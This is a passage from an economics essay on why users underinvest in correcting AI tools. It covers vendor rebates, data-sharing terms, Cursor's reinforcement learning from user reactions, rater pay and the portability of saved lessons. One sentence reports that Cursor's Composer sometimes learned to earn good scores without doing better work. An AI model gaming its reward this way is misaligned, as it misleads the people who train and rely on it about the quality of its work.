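If the lawyer's firm changes vendor, its stored notes and any custom training may stay with the old one. The firm loses s, but the old vendor can still use whatever general lesson it learned, and the system the firm helped train continues to serve the firm's competitors. The calculation therefore applies λ only to the specific gain.

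When a vendor withdraws a model, the customer may lose the lesson without having done anything. Notes and instructions are text, so the customer can load them into the successor. But an instruction written to work around one model's tendencies may be useless or harmful with another. A lesson in the old weights survives only if the vendor trains it into the new ones. If the vendor doesn't, the other million users lose it too, and $20 overstates the general gain.

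An employee can also leave while the employer stays with the same vendor. In an example from Ekelhart and colleagues, a customer support worker replaces the AI's reply with one that makes an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs both replies, a quality team approves the new one as a model answer, and the pair becomes training data showing which reply to prefer. Engineers use such data to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, and build it into the next assistant. If the worker then leaves, they keep the judgement behind the correction but lose access to the assistant, which the employer continues to use.

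The employer and the employee can therefore value the same correction differently. Suppose the employee has a 50% chance of leaving the job, while the employer has only a 10% chance of losing the tool. If either would otherwise get the full $8, the correction is worth $4 to the employee and $7.20 to the employer. If the correction costs $5, the employer wants it made but the employee would rather skip it. An employer can overcome this by making corrections part of the job, as long as it can tell careful corrections from careless ones.

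### Correcting without sharing

The lawyer can decide separately whether to save the rule for her own use and whether to send it to the vendor. Suppose that $3 of the $5 pays for working out the rule and saving it as an instruction, and $2 pays for explaining it to the vendor. Saving it is worthwhile because she spends $3 to gain $4, but sending it would cost her $2 and gain her only a thousandth of a cent.

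The vendor now has to pay the lawyer at least $2 for the explanation, up from $1. She can keep the $1 profit from her private fix whether or not she shares it, so that profit no longer helps cover the cost of sharing.

A customer's firm may also lose business if she shares the lesson from a correction and the improvement helps rival firms. If the expected loss is $3, the rebate has to reach $5. If it is more than $8, the vendor won't be willing to pay a large enough rebate. Much of that loss is a gain for the rivals, so sharing the lesson may still be better for society.

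*Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) analyses a similar choice by firms that improve equipment for their own use. A firm can keep its improvement secret or reveal it, in which case the manufacturer may develop it further and sell the result to everyone, including the firm's rivals. The firm benefits from revealing it if the better product is worth more to the firm than the advantage it gives up over those rivals.

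Suppose an improvement is worth $8 to the firm that made it if kept secret. If the firm reveals it, the manufacturer's version would be worth $16 to either firm and cost $2 to adopt. If the innovator loses 20 cents for every dollar its rival gains, revealing is worth $16 − $3.20 − $2 = $10.80, so it is better than secrecy. If it loses 50 cents on the dollar, revealing is worth only $6, so secrecy is better. The two options are equal at 37.5 cents. An improvement that suits the innovator better than its rival is safer to reveal, because the rival gains less from it. But it must still suit the rival well enough that the rival would buy it, since the manufacturer in the model won't develop it for one customer.

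The real cases fit this reasoning. Staff in clinical laboratories published their modifications to a blood analyser made by Technicon, which adopted more than twenty of them without paying. Most of these staff worked for publicly supported institutions and competed for scientific credit rather than customers. Australian libraries, which served separate groups of readers, shared changes to their computer catalogues. IBM, which competed directly with other chip makers, was more cautious. It at first withheld its method for wiring chips with copper, then gradually released more of it, partly because suppliers wouldn't build the machines for a single buyer.

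A law firm has the same reason to share its corrections if the vendor can do something the firm can't. A standing instruction may be good enough for a question about one amended section, but the firm needs the vendor to add a database of dated statutes to handle amended law in general. It can only get that by explaining what keeps going wrong.

### Where AI models differ from workers

A firm loses the work of an employee who moves to a rival, but the lawyer's tool will work as well as before even if the vendor copies her lesson to a million customers. The lesson is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it without using it up. Poaching therefore can't be what discourages general corrections. Long contracts wouldn't help much either, because they protect the specific gain but not the other $20.

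The conclusion that people correct too little still holds, but for a different reason. The lawyer keeps the lesson when others use it, but she isn't paid for their benefit. Copying also makes the shortfall larger, because a copied correction can help many users at once, while a trained worker can normally help only one employer at a time. Under Becker's distinction between training and research, a general correction is closer to an unpatented invention than to a worker's skill.

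An AI model has no wage to give up, but its owner can pay in the model's place, by charging the customer less. This works whenever the vendor's gain covers the user's loss:

φαNg ≥ c − (1 − λ)s

In the example, the right-hand side is $1 and the vendor's gain is $20 times α, so the vendor needs to capture only 5% of the general gain. If competition forced it to pass the entire gain on to customers, it would pay nothing, just as Becker's firms pay nothing for skills that rivals reward in full. An AI vendor may keep part of the gain because rivals can't copy its model's weights, much as employers keep part of the gain from training because of wage compression.

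A vendor that learns from corrections can also raise its prices. For general corrections, this makes almost no difference to what users do, because even a vendor that captured all the value would reduce the lawyer's return by only a thousandth of a cent. That vendor would also have more money for rebates. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the leading vendor keeps all the extra value that its learning creates, and consumers can end up worse off because a weaker rival stops competing for them with low prices. The outcome is still efficient, because vendors compete for customers with upfront subsidies that reflect the value of future learning. This requires flexible prices. If every product had to be free, customers would choose by current quality alone and ignore what the vendor could learn from them.

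Specific corrections are more vulnerable to price rises. Once the lawyer has taught the tool her firm's habits, leaving would be expensive, so the vendor can charge her more to stay, which is the hold-up problem again. If the vendor takes half of the $8, even a lawyer who is certain to stay gets only $4, so she doesn't make a correction that costs her $5. The prediction that loyal users correct without payment therefore fails when a vendor can raise the price for an individual customer. It holds better with a fixed price list or a long contract.

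Competition can limit hold-up. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a long-term customer benefits from keeping the losing vendor competitive, because that vendor's offers restrain future prices. The leading vendor has to charge less to keep such a customer, so it earns less from learning about individuals than from pooling data from all its customers.

Many corrections are also by-products of work that people have to do anyway. The lawyer will fix her letter whether or not the tool improves. If the tool has access to the final letter and the contract allows the vendor to use it, the correction takes almost no extra work. The vendor then gets the edits without paying for them, much as Hagiu and Wright assume, and the theory of underinvestment barely applies.

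The theory still applies to whatever the finished letter leaves out, such as the reason for a change. Explaining a change is extra work, as is writing a standing instruction, reporting a fault that did no harm this time, or removing a client's details so that the vendor can look at a case. We should therefore expect many edits and far fewer explanations.

Finally, some people correct AI systems out of goodwill. In the example, a lawyer who gets $1 of satisfaction from helping would make the correction without a rebate. Goodwill has to make up for whatever effort the user's own benefit doesn't justify, so it is more likely to produce a click than a report that takes an hour. It can also run out, especially if users start to feel they are doing unpaid work for a profitable company.

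### Will people keep supplying knowledge?

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) models the behavior of unpaid contributors. The model is based on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and AI companies collect training data. Contributors want questions answered and get an extra reward, such as a better reputation, for answering one themselves, but they can also wait for somebody else to do it. The worry is that if AI answers the easy questions, people will stop contributing and future models will have nothing to learn from.

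Gans argues that this is unlikely, because AI makes waiting less attractive. Suppose an answer costs any contributor $2, plus a personal cost spread evenly between $0 and $20. Each contributor values having the question answered at $10, gets $1 more for answering it themselves, and values a benefit 10% less if it comes one round later. In equilibrium, people answer if their personal cost is below about $3.14. If AI answers every question with a personal cost of up to $2, the remaining questions are harder, and a contributor can no longer count on the next person finding them easy. The limit rises to about $4.12, so AI and people together cover more questions than people did alone.

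The same mechanism weakens the effect of payment. Paying for answers makes everyone more likely to respond, which gives each contributor another reason to wait. Gans finds that an AI company would not pay for some answers that are worth more than they cost.

Since then, activity on Stack Overflow has collapsed. According to Catrinescu's figures, the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. These figures don't refute Gans's prediction, because the decline began before ChatGPT and the prediction is about which questions get answered, not how many people ask. But Gans also warned that a site funded by advertising might lose too much traffic to cover its fixed costs, and that risk now looks serious.

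Customers also have a reason to wait when thousands of them run into the same error, because each can assume that somebody else has reported it. The calculation above treats every correction as new, but the tenth report about section 574b adds little beyond confirming the first nine. A private report to a vendor also earns no public reputation, which was one of the rewards that kept Stack Overflow going.

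Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar are less optimistic than Gans. In their model, people make less effort when AI gives them better advice about their own situations, and so they produce less new general knowledge for everyone. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back strongly enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person chose sensibly at every step. This result assumes that advice about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. It also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, and in a version where AI adds some, part of the knowledge survives. Better pooling of what people learn always helps, which for corrections is an argument for raising φ.

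Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, adds the problem of facts that change. People can find out a fact themselves, at a cost, or ask a model for almost nothing. What they write then becomes training data for the next model. People who found out the fact themselves contribute current knowledge, while those who asked pass on the model's answer, even if it is out of date.

While the model is accurate, asking it is more worthwhile than finding out for oneself, so more people ask. The next model's training text then contains less current information, and accuracy falls until the two options are equally worthwhile. At that point, people are on average no better off than if the model didn't exist. If a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3, accuracy settles at 0.7. If 5% of facts change with each release and copying is otherwise perfect, maintaining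 that accuracy requires about 12% of the training text to come from people who found out for themselves.

That bleak result assumes that everyone has the same cost of finding out. When Le spreads the cost evenly between 0 and 0.6 and has the model write 30% of its training text, its accuracy settles at 0.81. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the model, and the gains go to people with high costs.

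Le tested the copying part of the theory by training small language models on a mix of fresh text and earlier models' output. The text described 2,000 fictional people and the cities they lived in. In one setting, 30% of the text was fresh, 40% of the people moved between model generations, and each model started from its predecessor's weights. These models named an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models given only fresh text. The part about how people choose between asking and finding out for themselves has been simulated but not tested on real users.

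Le's model has a better outcome if some users check the AI's answers and look for the answer themselves only when the AI is wrong. With a checking cost of 0.05, the population settles into a stable mixture of people who check and people who just ask, and both accuracy and the average payoff rise to about 0.93. Checking stops being worthwhile when the checking cost exceeds 0.21. The lawyer is one of these checkers, which suggests that a tool that links each claim to the dated text of the statute could do a lot of good.

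However, Le assumes that what checkers write gets into the training data automatically. If the lawyer's corrected letter never leaves her firm, easier checking will protect her client without improving the next model.

Gans and Le also differ in what they assume about checking. Gans assumes that users can tell when the AI's answer is inadequate and then ask a person. In Le's model, people who don't check repeat wrong answers without knowing it. Gans's assumption is reasonable for errors that users notice easily, such as a program that won't run. A repealed rule cited in a fluent letter is closer to Le's case, and a lawyer who doesn't notice it won't correct it.

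## What vendors gain from corrections and what they give in return

Explaining a legal mistake to a vendor takes extra work, but a programmer who deletes bad AI-written code has already shown the vendor that something was wrong. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on reactions like this and has published some of the results, which give a rough idea of what a vendor gains from corrections. Contract terms and price lists show what users get in return, which is often nothing beyond access to the product.

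### From a rejected edit to a new model

Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. A user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Models like this learn mainly in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the work. Cursor therefore also trains Composer using the behaviour of real users.

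The method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores what a model does and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond to it.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these interactions and turns the responses into scores, called rewards.
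4. The training program calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle begins again.

All this takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed matters because the training works best on reactions to the model's current version. With older reactions, Cursor is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, and the training needs large batches of them.

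One programmer's rejection therefore has almost no value to Cursor by itself, and a stockpile of last year's rejections probably isn't worth much either. Cursor needs many people who keep using the product. Those people don't have to do anything extra, so Cursor hardly faces the problem of the lawyer who won't spend $5 on an explanation. But Cursor has to guess what they wanted from their behaviour, and Composer has sometimes learned to earn good scores without doing better work.

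### What the measured gains show

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what happens. For Composer 1.5, it reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are small, but they can add up. If Cursor had a million users who each sent one dissatisfied message a day and spent a minute on it, cutting such messages by 3.13% would save each person about two seconds a day, worth 2.6 cents at $50 an hour. Together they would save more than 520 hours a day, worth about $26,000.

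Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. An edit that stays in the code may also be wrong, since programmers can miss bugs. The figures also don't show whether the changes brought in any revenue, or whether Cursor could have achieved as much by spending the same money on more simulated training. A vendor would need that last comparison to decide how much to pay for corrections.

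The evidence for Tab, another of Cursor's models, is a little more informative. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They wanted it to show fewer suggestions that people would reject.

In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

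0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher reward if it makes a suggestion only when the probability that the user will accept it is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. So users benefited mostly from fewer interruptions, and the model learned from their rejections when to suggest nothing.

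GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, gives less detail about its assistant, Copilot. It built the first models from public code and hand-written examples, then started adding records of how Microsoft employees used the product. GitHub reports that this led to "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages. It published no figures and made the claim while asking users to share their own data, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

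Microsoft pays the employees who make the corrections and owns GitHub, which benefits from them, so GitHub doesn't need to offer Microsoft a rebate in return. GitHub also plans to start using its own employees' data.

### Which users share by default

Whether a vendor may train on a user's reactions depends mainly on the type of account. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* describes how the rules for individual Copilot accounts changed on 24 April 2026. The data GitHub may now use include suggestions that users accepted or modified, even if they gave no explicit feedback, as well as ratings, comments in the code, file names and the code around the cursor. Opting out stops only future collection.

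Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude, the company's AI system. Anthropic keeps new chats for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if not.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties the choice to a setting called Keep activity. In March 2025, Google described an earlier version of this setting as on by default for adults. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even when the user deletes their activity.

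Many developers use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. In 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* distinguished between unpaid and paid use.

| Vendor | Consumer accounts | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+: trains unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise: no training | The change covers only individual Copilot accounts |
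| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max: the user chooses | Outside the consumer training terms | Outside the consumer training terms |
| OpenAI | May train, depending on the user's settings | No training unless the organisation chooses to share | No training unless the organisation chooses to share |
| Google | Uses chats to improve its models unless Keep activity is off | Google Workspace: no training outside the customer's organisation without permission | Unpaid: used to improve products. Paid: not used (2025 terms) |

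These rules cover ordinary use, but sending feedback can be an exception. The table also shows that paying doesn't always protect a user's data, since Copilot Pro+ and Claude Max are paid plans that follow the consumer rules.

### Why businesses get different terms

A law firm may want more for a correction than the vendor would pay, because sharing it can help rival firms. The vendor could turn training on by default and hope nobody objects, but it would risk losing the customer.

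A simple rule captures the vendor's choice. Let D be the yearly value of a customer's data to the vendor, R the yearly profit from that customer, and q the extra probability that the customer leaves if the vendor trains on its data. Training by default pays if:

D > qR

The numbers in this example are invented. An individual customer brings in $240 a year, has data worth $10 to the vendor, and is 1 percentage point more likely to leave if the vendor trains on that data. The vendor would gain $10 and expect to lose $2.40, so it trains. A bank brings in $500,000 a year, has data worth $20,000, and is 5 percentage points more likely to leave. The vendor would gain $20,000 and expect to lose $25,000, so it doesn't train on the bank's data. With a customer who pays nothing, the vendor has no current profit to lose.

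Google's 2025 API terms fit this rule well. A developer who used the free quota let Google use the content to improve its products. Once the developer activated a billing account, Google stopped using their prompts and responses for this purpose, even for services that remained free.

Another explanation is legal. Business contracts often make the vendor a processor, meaning a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf, and Google's terms for paid use refer to this role. A customer may also have no right to share what its own clients told it. Organisations that share data with OpenAI have to confirm that they have the necessary permissions, which a law firm often couldn't do at any price. Both explanations are plausible, and both predict that the vendor will ask business customers before training on their data.

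Employees can undermine their employer's decision by using a personal account. If a programmer leaves the training setting on, the employer's code may reach the vendor, and the employer bears any loss. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* therefore bars using personal Copilot plans on university code unless the user has turned training off and has written approval. GitHub also excludes enterprise-owned repositories from training.

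These rules probably limit what vendors can learn. Under the default terms, vendors get plenty of data about how individuals use AI, but much less about how a bank's analysts or a firm's lawyers correct it. Those corrections are often the hardest to get elsewhere.

### Free tokens for shared traffic

OpenAI offers some API customers free tokens in return for sharing data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, as of September 2026 eligible customers in its higher usage tiers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Those in the two lowest tiers get up to a quarter as much. The allowance covers only traffic that the customer shares, and OpenAI can end the programme with 30 days' notice.

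The value depends on the model and on how much of the traffic is output, which costs more than input. OpenAI's September list price for GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest large model in the offer, was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the smaller models, is listed at $0.75 for input and $4.50 for output.

| Daily allowance | If every token were output | If 80% were input |
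|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens on GPT-5.6 Sol | $20.00 | $7.20 |
| 10 million tokens on GPT-5.4 mini | $45.00 | $15.00 |
| Both | $65.00 | $22.20 |
| Both, in the lowest tiers | $16.25 | $5.55 |

The middle column is an upper limit that no customer could quite reach, because every request needs some input. Using more expensive eligible models would raise that limit. At the more realistic mix, a customer who used the whole allowance every day would save about $8,100 a year, which would help a small start-up but be trivial to a bank.

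Even these figures may overstate the benefit. OpenAI promised the $4 and $20 prices only until 21 November 2026. It was also selling the newer GPT-6 Sol, which wasn't part of the offer, for half as much. A customer who would otherwise have used GPT-6 Sol saves at most $10 a day on the larger models, instead of $20. A customer who wouldn't have bought the tokens gains even less. The rebate probably costs OpenAI less than the list price, because OpenAI provides computing time instead of cash.

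The bigger problem is that the rebate is based on volume, so a developer who shares a million tokens of routine requests gets as much as one who shares a million tokens full of careful explanations. Ordinary API traffic also may not contain many corrections. If a customer's employee rewrites an answer in the customer's own software, OpenAI doesn't see the edit unless the customer sends it back, for example in a follow-up request.

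Two smaller rebates come closer to paying for expertise. OpenAI lets customers run up to seven evaluations a week for free if they share them. An evaluation tests how well a model performs a task, so it can contain the customer's own idea of a good answer. OpenAI also offers a discount to customers who share the data they use for reinforcement fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular task by rewarding good answers.

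For a model based on o4-mini, sharing that data halves the price of later use, from $4 to $2 per million input tokens and from $16 to $8 per million output tokens. A customer who processes 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a month would save $36 a month. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, so this discount is ending.

Free consumer plans look like a much larger rebate. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes them as implicit exchanges, in which people give the platform rights to their data in return for a free or subsidised service. This fits Google's unpaid API quota, where sharing was a condition of free use. It fits Copilot less well, because users who opt out of training keep the same features, so the free plan may draw people to Copilot without giving them a reason to leave training on.

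### What vendors pay professional raters

Vendors do pay contractors cash to judge their models' answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people to review real ChatGPT conversations. A reviewer reads a user's prompt, summarises what the person seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. OpenAI removes usernames and tries to filter out personal information, but acknowledges that some gets through.

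*OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the contractors were paid more than $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, the $20 ceiling on a million shared tokens would buy 24 minutes of a reviewer's time. The user who wrote the prompt gets nothing for it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers.

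Pay for this kind of work varies widely. One worker, who also reviewed real, anonymised chats, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, paid $17 to $20 an hour. But some Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that they made about $4 or $5 an hour once they counted unpaid meetings and training (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*).

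Google's raters start at $16 an hour, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater's time for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. She began to doubt the quality of her work. A user who needs a correct answer has a better reason to check it than a rater who is running out of time.

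Specialists earn more. OpenAI paid over 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, Fortune (2025) reported. In another project, freelancers documented how people in various occupations do their work, and one contractor told Digital Today that the pay was at least $50 an hour. Banks' own analysts could probably supply similar knowledge by correcting AI tools at work, but the banks' contracts usually keep those corrections out of training, so vendors pay specialists partly to replace them.

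Raters and users aren't interchangeable, though. Project Lily's reviewers look for problems such as flattery, condescension and unclear writing, and check facts only for obvious mistakes. They would probably give good marks to a fluent letter that cited the repealed version of section 574b. To find that error, a vendor would need a legal expert.

Suppose a vendor pays a legal expert $150 an hour to check letters. If the expert takes 20 minutes per letter and finds one such error in every ten, each error costs the vendor $500 to find. The lawyer in the earlier example finds the error during work her client is already paying for, so the only added cost is $5 worth of her time to explain it.

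Vendors save the most on reactions that take users no effort. If Cursor paid raters $16 an hour to spend one minute on each of just 1% of Tab's 400 million daily requests, it would spend over $1 million a day. Instead, Cursor gets users' reactions as a by-product of a service they already wanted.

### Why the price of a correction is so low

Because data are non-rival, the total value of corrections can grow faster than the number of users. If each of the million users in the earlier example makes one new correction a month, worth $20 on average, their corrections are worth $20 million a month.

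With two million users, there would be twice as many corrections, and each would help twice as many people, so the total would quadruple to $80 million. If the second million users made the same corrections as the first million, the total would only double, to $40 million. Neither Cursor nor GitHub has shown where real products fall between these two cases, because their results don't compare different amounts of data.

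Economists call it increasing returns when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti with showing that non-rival data produce such returns and a conflict between private incentives and social efficiency. For example, a lesson from Copilot users' corrections might help the users of every other programming assistant, but GitHub would help its competitors by sharing it. GitHub promises in its terms not to share users' data with outside model providers for their own training, which protects both users' privacy and GitHub's advantage.

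Corrections are valuable in total because many people can use the same one, but a user who offers one may still have little bargaining power. If ten lawyers can each explain the change to section 574b, the vendor needs only one of them and can pay whoever asks for the least.

Privacy can lose market value in a similar way. According to *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), Acemoglu and co-authors (2022) found that in markets where people's data resemble each other, anyone who sells their own data also reveals something about others, so people share more than is good for society. If the vendor can already predict most of what a person would reveal, it has less reason to pay them. Refusing to share also protects them less, because the vendor can infer much of the information from other people's data.

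Vendors may collect too many conversations and still get too few explanations of errors, which is consistent with the prediction that people correct too little. An ordinary conversation can expose other people's private information, and an explanation of an error can help a million strangers, but the user has little reason to count either effect. A rebate that pays by the token encourages users to share more conversations.

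A vendor with few competitors for users' data can push the price of corrections down further. Suppose many lawyers could each explain a different error, and their costs of doing so, minus what they would gain themselves, are spread evenly between $0 and $10. Each explanation is worth $10 to the vendor and $20 to everyone combined.

| Rebate | Lawyers who respond | Vendor's gain on each explanation | Vendor's average gain per lawyer |
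|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20% | $8 | $1.60 |
| $4 | 40% | $6 | $2.40 |
| $5 | 50% | $5 | $2.50 |
| $6 | 60% | $4 | $2.40 |
| $10 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

The vendor does best by offering a $5 rebate and getting only half of the explanations, although each would be worth more to society than it costs. A higher rebate would bring in more explanations, but the vendor would also have to pay more to people who would have responded for less.

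Dai and colleagues find the same kind of shortfall in a model where an AI company buys creative work, and it is worst for the most original creators because the company prefers representative data. If the same holds for corrections, a lawyer who corrects a mistake in an obscure area of law would be more underpaid, relative to the value of her knowledge, than one who corrects a common mistake. The comparison is limited because the creators in the model own what they sell and can work to improve it, whereas most users never receive an offer.

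Existing data deals suggest that whoever collects the data usually gets the money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only seven of 24 major deals for AI training data paid the people who had created the material. Google, for example, pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts that Reddit's users wrote for free. Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde, by contrast, receive a quarter of the revenue because their union had the power to negotiate for it. Users of AI products rarely have an organisation that can negotiate for them.

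### Who keeps the gain

When corrections improve a product, the vendor can keep the benefit as profit, cut its prices, or give customers a better product at the old price. Cursor's results are evidence of the third. If its improvements are real, users spent less time waiting and complaining, and they would keep that benefit as long as the price stayed the same. Cursor presumably also gains from users who stay longer or recommend the product, but it hasn't published the effect on its revenue.

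Free plans could be the upfront subsidies that Hagiu and Wright expect vendors to offer in return for future learning. But vendors also use free plans to attract people who will pay later, so a free plan doesn't show that users are getting a fair price for their data.

Prices are hard to interpret too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have been passing gains from corrections on to customers, but cheaper hardware, a more efficient model or stronger competition could also have produced the cut. To measure how much corrections contributed, one would have to compare the vendor's costs, prices and profits with and without training on corrections, which a small A/B test of accepted edits can't do.

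So α, the vendor's share of the general gain, remains unknown. But giving users a larger share would do little to encourage corrections. GitHub gives programmers who have opted out of training the same Copilot features as those who haven't, so both groups benefit when other people's data improve the model. Even a vendor that passed the entire gain on to its customers would be rewarding them for using the product, whether or not they had ever corrected it.

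## Corrections that stay with the customer or the employer

Customers rarely earn much by sharing corrections with a vendor, so a customer that wants a return on its corrections has good reason to keep them private. The lawyer's firm can save its corrections where its own lawyers will benefit from them and the landlord's lawyers won't. The firm can use them for as long as it stays with the vendor.

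Keeping a correction private wastes effort when the lesson is general. If 1,000 firms each spend $3 working out the change to section 574b and saving it as an instruction, they spend $3,000 in total, when one firm could have worked it out and explained it to the vendor for $5. Keeping the firm's preferred way of addressing landlords private wastes nothing, because no other firm has a use for it.

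### Four places to keep a lesson

The simplest method is a file of written instructions. Any language model can read such a file, so the firm can take it to another vendor. Vendors have begun to agree on a common format. The magazine The World of Chinese (2026) reports that in late 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which users load to improve a model's work on specialised tasks. Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs have since adopted the format.

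A library of examples stores rejected drafts next to the versions the lawyers sent. Software finds the examples closest to the current task and adds them to the model's input. The examples record what the firm wanted, whatever model it was using, so they should carry over to a new model better than instructions do. But they also contain client information, which the firm may not be free to share with a new vendor.

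With saved memory, the vendor's software writes notes as people use the product. A lawyer may hardly notice that she is teaching it anything, but the vendor holds the notes and decides how she can export them.

The firm can also pay for a private fine-tuned model, which is a model trained further on the firm's own examples. What the model learns from them is stored in its weights or in an adapter. The firm usually can't download weights that a vendor hosts, but it can keep its own copy if it starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Even then, an adapter made for one model generally won't work on another.

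| Form | Moving to another vendor | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Library of examples | Easy to copy, if the firm kept the drafts and may disclose them | Keeps most of its value |
| Instruction files | Easy to copy | Rules about the work survive, but workarounds for the old model may not |
| Saved memory | Possible by export and import, with some loss | Usually carries over within the same product |
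| Private fine-tuned model | The firm usually has to train again | The firm has to train again |

This ranking is an inference from how each form works, not a measured result. It suggests a firm paying for private training should keep the examples, because it can use them to train another model.

Vendors now help new customers bring their memories with them. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the process:

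1. The user copies a prompt that Anthropic has written and gives it to their old AI service.
2. The old service lists what it has stored about the user. The prompt specifically asks for "Preferences and corrections I've made to your behavior".
3. The user pastes the list into Claude.
4. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review.

Some of what a user taught the old service can be lost in the transfer. The old service may leave things out, so the prompt also asks it to confirm that the list is complete. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate them. Claude's memory also focuses on work and may drop personal details. People who never turned on ChatGPT's memory have little to export, and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises them to turn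 it on and wait a few hours before exporting.

Google's *Make the switch* announces that Gemini users can import whole chat histories from other services. This is a fuller transfer because a chat history contains the bad answer and the user's objection as well as the resulting rule. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users first have to download their history from the old service, and the process can take up to a day.

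### What it costs to leave

In Becker's theory, a specific skill becomes useless when the worker leaves. A firm that can copy its lessons loses only part of their value when it changes vendor. If m is the part that survives the move, the expected return on a private correction is:

(1 − λ)s + λms

Suppose a lesson costs $5 to work out and record, and would save the firm $8 of later work, but there is a 50% chance that the firm changes vendor before it gets the benefit. If none of the lesson's value survives the move, the expected saving is $4, which is less than the cost, so the firm won't bother. If a quarter of the value survives, the firm breaks even, and if three quarters survives, the expected saving is $7. Better export tools should therefore lead customers to make more corrections.

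Portability also matters to customers who stay, because it limits what the vendor can charge them. Suppose the firm has saved 4,000 lessons at $5 each, or $20,000 in all, and a rival offers an equally good tool at the same price when the firm's contract comes up for renewal. The survival rates here are invented.

| How the firm kept its lessons | Share that survives | Lessons to redo | Cost of leaving |
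|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | 90% | 400 | $2,000 |
| Saved memory | 50% | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| Private fine-tuned model, examples discarded | 0% | 4,000 | $20,000 |

The current vendor can raise its price by almost the firm's cost of leaving without losing the firm. If the two have equal bargaining power, they might settle on an increase of half that cost. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm that expects it will save fewer lessons, keep its own copies or insist on a fixed price for several years.

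A low introductory price may also compensate the firm in advance for part of what it later loses to lock-in. A vendor that expects to profit from customers who can't easily leave has reason to offer such a price, like the upfront subsidies in Hagiu and Wright's model.

Vendors evidently believe that accumulated corrections keep people from leaving. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* appeals to users of rival products with the line "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work." A vendor loses when customers can leave easily, so it has little reason to build good export tools. But its rivals gain when those customers can switch easily, and a rival's import tool handles most of the transfer of corrections, even where no law requires the old vendor to help.

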